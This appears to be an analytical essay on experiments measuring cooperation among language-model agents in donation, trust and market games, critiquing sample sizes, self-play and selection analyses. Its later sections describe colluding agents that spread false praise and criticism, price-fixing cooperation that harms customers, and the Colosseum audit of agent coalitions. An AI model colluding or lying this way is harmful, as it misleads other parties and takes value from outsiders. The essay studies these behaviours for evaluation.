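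Cost is a weaker excuse for small samples than it used to be. Affonso spent $1,950 on 51,906 games, or less than four cents each. Even with Claude Opus 4.6, at about 15 cents a game, 50 games cost under $8. A gossip experiment costs more because nine agents also write messages and reflections, but with most models a laboratory can afford more than five runs.

### Does reasoning make cooperation follow incentives?

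Zhu and colleagues claim that reasoning models follow incentives more closely than chat models. This claim compares kinds of model, so the unit of analysis is now the model, and the sample size is eight.

At a discount factor of 0.1, where giving cannot raise the giver's own payoff, the four models labelled "reasoning" gave 14 per cent of the time on average and the four chat models gave 50 per cent. The eight models can be divided into two labelled groups of four in 70 ways, and 14 of these produce a gap at least this large in either direction, so assigning the labels at random would produce such a gap one time in five.

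The groups also differ in developer, size and training, and two of the labels are doubtful. Kimi-K2-Instruct is a different model from Kimi K2 Thinking, the version built to reason before it answers. Tewolde and colleagues class a smaller Qwen3 Instruct model as non-reasoning. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B as weaker at reasoning, to explain why both stopped giving when reflections were removed. The table shows how the results change if these two models move to the other group. Its figures are average percentages of turns in which agents gave.

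| Group | Open end, gossip | Open end, no gossip | Known end, gossip | Discount factor 0.1, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasoning" as labelled (4) | 85 | 0 | Under 1 | 14 |
| "Chat" as labelled (4) | 87 | 11 | 38 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini | 99 | 0 | 1 | Under 1 |
| The other six | 82 | 7 | 25 | 43 |

The pattern gets cleaner, which favours the claim, but one side now has only two models. The gap in the known-end column comes entirely from GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, because the other four models in the last row never gave in that condition.

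DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a much better comparison because the same model can run with thinking off or on. The prisoner's dilemma here is the two-way version that Zhu and colleagues call the indirect reciprocity game.

| Condition | Can cooperating pay? | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, open end, gossip | Yes | 94% | 100% | +6 ± 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, open end, gossip | Yes | 68% | 100% | +32 ± 17 |
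| Donation game, discount factor 0.1, gossip | No | 27% | 0% | −27 ± 36 |
| Donation game, open end, no gossip | No | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Donation game, known end, gossip | No | 0% | 0% | 0 |

All the differences are in the direction the claim predicts. The strongest evidence is the rise in the prisoner's dilemma, where thinking produced more cooperation because cooperation could lead to a higher payoff. The evidence that thinking curbs over-cooperation is weaker, because it rests on the third row, whose interval includes zero. In the last two rows, the model had no over-cooperation to curb. So for this model, I think the data support only the half of the claim about increasing cooperation.

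Other pairs show smaller effects. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash performed about equally well with and without reasoning. These results count against the warning, from the public goods study of reasoning models, that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative. They can't show whether it makes models more responsive to incentives, because similar averages can hide different responses to the same change in payoffs. The missing experiment is the four-condition design, run on half a dozen models whose thinking can be turned on or off, with perhaps 50 runs per cell.

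### Developers and generations

Some of the differences in cooperation that seemed to come from reasoning might instead come from the developer. In April 2026, Affonso reported on 25 models from seven developers and called the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. Average cooperation rates across ten kinds of cooperation game ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Each row below compares models that Affonso tested under the same design.

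| Series | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Mini" models | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, "Flash" models | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, "Pro" models | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, "Sonnet" models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
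| Anthropic, "Opus" models | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Knowing the developer helps predict the rates of Anthropic's larger models, which all fall within 2.5 points of one another. It helps very little for OpenAI and Google, because each developer's models span about 50 points. The rates also don't move steadily. Google's rose across three Flash models and then dropped by 20 points between two Pro versions, while OpenAI's larger models fell by 31 points and then recovered 25.

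Defection less than doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, while cooperation fell eightfold. Affonso therefore gets a headline figure wrong in warning that an organisation making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

Comparisons between rows are also risky because the models faced different partners. The larger models played each game once against each of a set of scripts, whereas the cheaper models played five times and also faced one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 50 per cent. If Haiku had faced partners as cooperative as Opus's and responded to cooperation and defection as it did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about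 37 to 51 per cent, closing nearly half of the gap between the two models. However, Haiku's own play caused some of the difference in partners' behaviour, because scripts such as tit-for-tat retaliate against defection.

The same model can produce different results in two studies. After its partner had cooperated, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in Pal and colleagues' tests, but 14 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Affonso interprets the low figure, together with a higher rate of cooperation after defection, as a strange habit of rewarding defectors, but the prompts may have caused this pattern. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter that stood for cooperation could change from one round to the next, so a model that repeated a letter from the history could defect by accident.

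A result tied to named models therefore goes out of date quickly. Affonso's 25 models include only one of the eight that Zhu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o Mini, and only one of the five that Pal and colleagues tested. A single version step moved Gemini's Pro models by 20 points. Anyone publishing a rate should give the exact model version and the date of the calls, and anyone repeating an older study on new models should also rerun at least one of the old ones. If the old model reproduces its old rate, a change in the new models' behaviour probably comes from the models, but if it doesn't, the prompt is the first thing to examine.

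## Testing mixed populations, exploiters and selection

Most of the cooperation rates so far come from groups in which every agent runs on the same model. In such a group, an agent that cooperates with everyone can behave the same way as one that cooperates only with cooperators, because neither ever meets a defector.

### What self-play hides

Cross-play means testing models against other models as well as copies of themselves. The grid below shows what this adds, using three simple strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.8, so it lasts five rounds on average. The conditional strategy is tit-for-tat. Each number is the expected total payoff for the strategy on the left.

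| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always defect | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The self-play results lie on the diagonal, where both cooperative strategies earn 10 points. The two strategies differ only against a defector. The unconditional cooperator earns nothing and gives its opponent 15 points, while the conditional one loses the first round and then protects itself by defecting.

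The first column helps identify an agent's motive. If the prompt tells an agent that its partner is a script that always cooperates, a self-interested agent should defect throughout and earn 15. An agent that earns only 10 is either generous or has failed to notice that defecting would earn more.

A study should publish the whole grid of pairings, with a cooperation rate, a payoff and the number of games in each cell. Six models make 21 pairings in a symmetric game, counting each model against itself, and 36 in a game with two roles, such as the trust game. A single average per model is not enough because it depends on which other models are in the pool. With one agent of each kind, the defector has the best average in the grid (9, against 8 for the conditional strategy). With three conditional agents instead of one, the conditional strategy leads by 8.8 to 8.2.

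The pool should also include scripts that always defect and always cooperate, since a handful of commercial models may contain neither.

### A silent defector and two liars

In one test of their gossip games, Zhu and colleagues included a single exploiter that always defected and never sent a message. The other agents gave to it less often after 30 encounters than after 8, but kept cooperating with one another at a high rate, so they had not become less generous overall. Agents running on reasoning models criticised the defector in 92.2 per cent of encounters. Agents running on chat models were also mostly negative about it, but milder.

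This is better evidence of discrimination than self-play can provide, but the defector never reports, which gives donors a second reason to refuse it. A donor gains nothing by giving to a recipient that never reports and loses nothing by refusing, so a self-interested donor that had noticed the silence would refuse even if the recipient's record were spotless. Adding a second script that always defects but reports honestly would separate refusals based on the recipient's record from refusals based on its silence.

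In a group of nine, each agent can have only eight encounters without meeting anyone twice. Thirty encounters would require a larger group or repeat meetings, and with repeat meetings an agent could be retaliating for its own losses without having read any gossip.

The other test used two colluders that always defected, falsely praised each other and spread false criticism of the regular agents. Zhu and colleagues report that the regular agents earned more than the colluders with most models, and say that capable agents checked reports against one another. The text does not name the models whose regular agents lost, but the plot of the earnings gaps has a scale from −6 to 8, which suggests that some of the losses, or the uncertainty around them, were large.

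A positive gap is also easier to achieve than it may seem. Suppose seven regular agents and two colluders play the two-way donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and every pair meets once. The regular agents always give to each other, and give to a colluder with probability q. Each regular agent then earns 24 − 2q and each colluder earns 35q, so the regular agents earn more as long as q is below about 0.65. They could therefore pass the test while giving to known defectors more than half the time.

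Two error rates would be more informative than the gap: how often agents give to a defector that someone has praised, and how often they refuse a cooperator that someone has defamed. Self-interested agents should have low rates of both. If a quarter of possible partners are colluders, a donor in the one-way game loses 1 point by giving to an honest recipient and can expect about 0.75 × 0.99 × 5, or 3.7, in return, provided that honest donors reward good reports. A donor that gives to a colluder loses 1 point and gets nothing back, because the colluder will criticise the donor whatever the donor does. An agent that gives to both kinds of recipient once their conduct is clear is cooperating unconditionally.

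### Letting the better earners multiply

Operators tend to keep agents that earn more and drop the rest. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this process. At each step, a strategy's new share of the population is

old share × the strategy's average payoff ÷ the population's average payoff.

If a population starts with a third of its agents using each of the three strategies in the grid, the average payoffs are 6.7 for always cooperating, 9 for always defecting and 8 for the conditional strategy, and the population's average is 7.9. The defectors' share therefore rises from 33 to 38 per cent in the first step. Repeating the calculation gives the following shares.

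| Step | Always cooperate | Always defect | Conditional | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 53% | 37% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2% | 50% | 48% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 10% | 89% | 9.1 |
| 30 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 99% | 10.0 |

Defectors become more common at first because they can exploit the unconditional cooperators. As those cooperators disappear, defectors increasingly meet each other or agents that punish them, and the conditional strategy takes over. An experimenter who stopped at step 5 would conclude that selection favours defection.

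The outcome also depends on the starting mix and the length of the game. If conditional agents begin at 5 per cent and the other two strategies share the rest equally, defectors take over permanently. If the game lasts only one round, defectors win from any starting mix that includes them, because conditional agents have no chance to respond.

Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators earn as much as conditional cooperators, so selection no longer removes the few that remain.

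Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of this process on their six models, starting from equal shares. The table uses their scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation). The last column shows what GPT-4o would earn among the models that remained.

| Mechanism | Average at the start | Average after selection | GPT-4o against the final population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | −0.335 |
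| Same partners, repeated | 0.587 | 0.992 | 0.643 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 | 0.251 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 0.372 |

Without a mechanism, the process removed GPT-4o and most of the already low cooperation. The final average across the four games was 0.021, with a standard error of 0.021. These figures would result if three games ended in complete defection and the fourth kept about 8 per cent of the possible gains.

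Selection pushed the population almost to full cooperation with each of the three mechanisms in the other rows. It also changed how the models ranked by payoff. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the equal mix but the second-lowest after selection, because it had done well partly by exploiting models that were no longer in the population.

This is encouraging for designers because, under these mechanisms, operators that pursue higher payoffs will tend to choose models that cooperate successfully with one another. However, Tewolde and colleagues have no such result for reputation, the mechanism closest to gossip, because the calculation needs a payoff for each fixed match-up and agents under reputation change partners every round.

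The results provide much less evidence about motive. The calculation keeps the payoffs and each model's behavior fixed and changes only how much weight each model gets, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros replayed the matches in their tournaments after each change in the population. A rise from 0.587 to 0.992 therefore does not mean that any model learned to follow incentives.

Selection can even hide over-cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes overly nice under contracts, and that this problem typically went away as the occasional defectors, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, became rarer. Claude's score rose from 0.557 in the equal mix to 0.798 against the final population because its mix of partners changed, even though its behaviour in any given match-up stayed the same.

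GPT-4o's removal is just as ambiguous, because selection removes both generous and erratic agents if they earn less. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as excessively cooperative and not very sensitive to incentives, but some GPT-4o agents in CoopEval recognised the best action and then randomised to be unpredictable.

An experimenter can maintain the selection pressure by holding always-defecting scripts at, say, 5 per cent of the population at every step. In the example above, an unconditional cooperator would then earn 9.5 and a conditional one 9.7, so selection would continue to favour the conditional cooperator.

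### Generations of agents

In replicator dynamics, strategies only become more or less common, but new agents can also learn from successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes tried to capture this learning in an experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2025, first released in 2024).

Twelve copies of a model each wrote a strategy and then played 12 rounds of a donation game. Every agent started with 10 units. Donors chose how much to give up, and recipients received twice that amount. A donor could see what its recipient had given the last time it was a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents survived. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

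| Model | Change in share donated per generation, best run | Scale of the plots of final resources | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | Up to 6,000 units | Large |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | Up to 600 units | Large |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | Up to 40 units | Small, with a decline in every run |

Claude's agents also gave more in the first generation. In a variant where agents could spend resources to punish others, only Claude's agents used the option to raise cooperation further.

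The difference in resources exaggerates the difference in generosity, because gifts double in value and the gains compound. If roles are random and donors give a fifth of what they hold, average resources grow about 10 per cent a round, from 10 units to 31 after 12 rounds. If donors give three times that share, the average reaches 233. The share donated is therefore a better measure of behaviour than the final balance.

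Vallinder and Hughes attribute Claude's rise partly to norms that rewarded generous agents, because more generous agents survived in six of the ten generations in Claude's best run and in only two of GPT-4o's. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads at least six times 38 per cent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues' more basic objection is that these games had a finite horizon, so cooperation was not an equilibrium, and that donors relied on a central record of everyone's behaviour. They add that the results depend on favourable initial conditions and cover few models.

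If the agents knew when the game would end, the objection clearly holds only for the last round, since early gifts could still benefit the donor for the reasons Kreps and colleagues gave. The survival rule makes a last-round gift even worse for a donor that wants its strategy to survive, because only the richest half continue and the gift leaves the donor poorer and a rival richer.

Rising donations therefore show that Claude's agents wrote strategies under which generosity could spread in a group of only Claude agents. That matters to a company deploying many copies of one model, but it doesn't measure incentive alignment, since it doesn't show whether the agents gave because they benefited from it. The donations in round 12 and a rerun with a random ending would help answer that question. Replacing one agent in each generation with a script that never gives would test whether the norms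 could last with an exploiter in the group.

### From donations to investments and markets

A model's behaviour in a donation game is useful to a designer only if it predicts what the model will do elsewhere. The investment game and the market from Zhu and colleagues can be used to test directly whether it does.

The investment game is a trust game in which the software triples the amount an investor sends to a responder. Without gossip, the responder gains nothing by returning any of that amount. The market has six sellers and six buyers. Each seller chooses high or low quality, and each buyer chooses a customised product, a standard one or nothing.

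| Seller's and buyer's payoffs | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2 and 3 | 0 and 2 |
| Low quality | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Without reviews, sellers have no reason to supply high quality. The next table lists three measures of over-cooperation from open-ended games without gossip. A self-interested agent should score zero on each.

| Model | Gifts in the donation game | Share returned by responders | High-quality products from sellers |
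|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 67% | 0% |

GPT-4o Mini was the most generous donor and responder, but its sellers never supplied a good product. o4-mini was less generous in those roles, but its sellers did supply good products. An experimenter who had labelled GPT-4o Mini "generous" and o4-mini "strategic" after the donation game would have wrongly predicted which model's sellers would supply good products. This is probably because words such as "seller" and "quality" suggest different conduct from "donor" and "cooperate". Rerunning the market with neutral labels would test this.

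With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner did well in both settings. Its investors sent 70 per cent of their holdings, and its responders returned 47 per cent of the tripled sum, or about 1.4 units for every unit invested. In the market, 99 per cent of its products were high quality and 95 per cent of purchases were customised, so both sides earned close to the 2 and 3 units possible under full cooperation.

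Sellers in Kimi-K2's market cooperated but did not benefit from it. They too supplied high quality 99 per cent of the time once buyers could review them. Yet buyers chose the customised product in only 38 per cent of cases, although it is the better choice whenever they expect high quality more than half the time. Sellers earned 0.76 on average, compared with 1.05 without reviews, while buyers' earnings doubled from 1.17 to 2.33. The sellers' loss is within the margin of error, but they gained nothing from supplying high quality, which a measure of product quality alone would not have shown.

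Results from five or nine agents may also be a poor guide to how five hundred would behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not change in proportion to group size.

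A bigger group also needs a different gossip system, because the full log would no longer fit in a prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would save space, but it would leave out the standing of the agents that the partner had refused. Donors need that information to tell whether a refusal was punishment or selfishness, so the retrieval step should also fetch the earlier reports about those agents.

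### When the cost falls on someone else

The payoffs in these games measure only the effects on the players. This omits nothing in a donation game, since a gift creates 4 units and harms nobody, but in other games the players may gain by harming someone outside the game.

In the traveler's dilemma, for example, CoopEval counts it as full cooperation when both sellers charge $5 instead of the competitive $2, but their customers would call it price-fixing. Suppose each seller has one customer, who values the product at $6.

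| | Both sellers charge $2 | Both sellers charge $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller earns | $2 | $5 |
| Each customer gains | $4 | $1 |
| Total per sale | $6 | $6 |

Here cooperation between the sellers creates nothing. It moves $3 per sale from the customer to the seller.

Repetition supports this kind of cooperation as it does the other kinds. A seller that undercuts its partner earns $6 once and $2 from then on, so the formula for Grim gives a threshold of (6 − 5)/(6 − 2), or 0.25, which is half the threshold in the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma. After selection under repetition, the average across four games is 0.992, so no single game can fall short by more than about 0.03. The surviving sellers must therefore have earned about $4.90 or more out of a possible $5.

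To detect collusion, an experimenter has to give outsiders payoffs and report them separately from the agents' payoffs. If the agents earn more while the outsiders earn less, the cooperation rate alone is misleading. The two groups' combined payoff shows whether the agents created value or only took it from the outsiders.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, formalises a similar idea for agents that are supposed to work on a shared task. It looks for coalitions that pursue their own goal and measures regret, the difference between the best result the whole group could have achieved and the result it did achieve. Incompetence can also cause regret, so evaluators need to compare it with the regret of the same agents on the same task when they cannot form a coalition.

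*Colosseum* also compares the agents' actions with their conversations, which a language model judges for signs of collusion. Both are necessary because agents may discuss a scheme that they never carry out, or coordinate without discussing it. ALIGN's two colluders never cooperated, even with each other, so cooperation rates alone would not distinguish them from ordinary defectors. Comparing their reports with the software's record would reveal the collusion, because each praised the other for gifts that were never made. In a gossip experiment, researchers should therefore break down the share of false reports by who wrote them and whom they were about.

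The tests for incentive alignment also work on collusion. Sellers that keep prices high because it is profitable should undercut each other in a round they know is the last. Those that still keep prices high in that round are probably following a habit or an instruction. Shorter contracts between sellers may break up a cartel that follows incentives, but would do little about one that follows habit or instructions.
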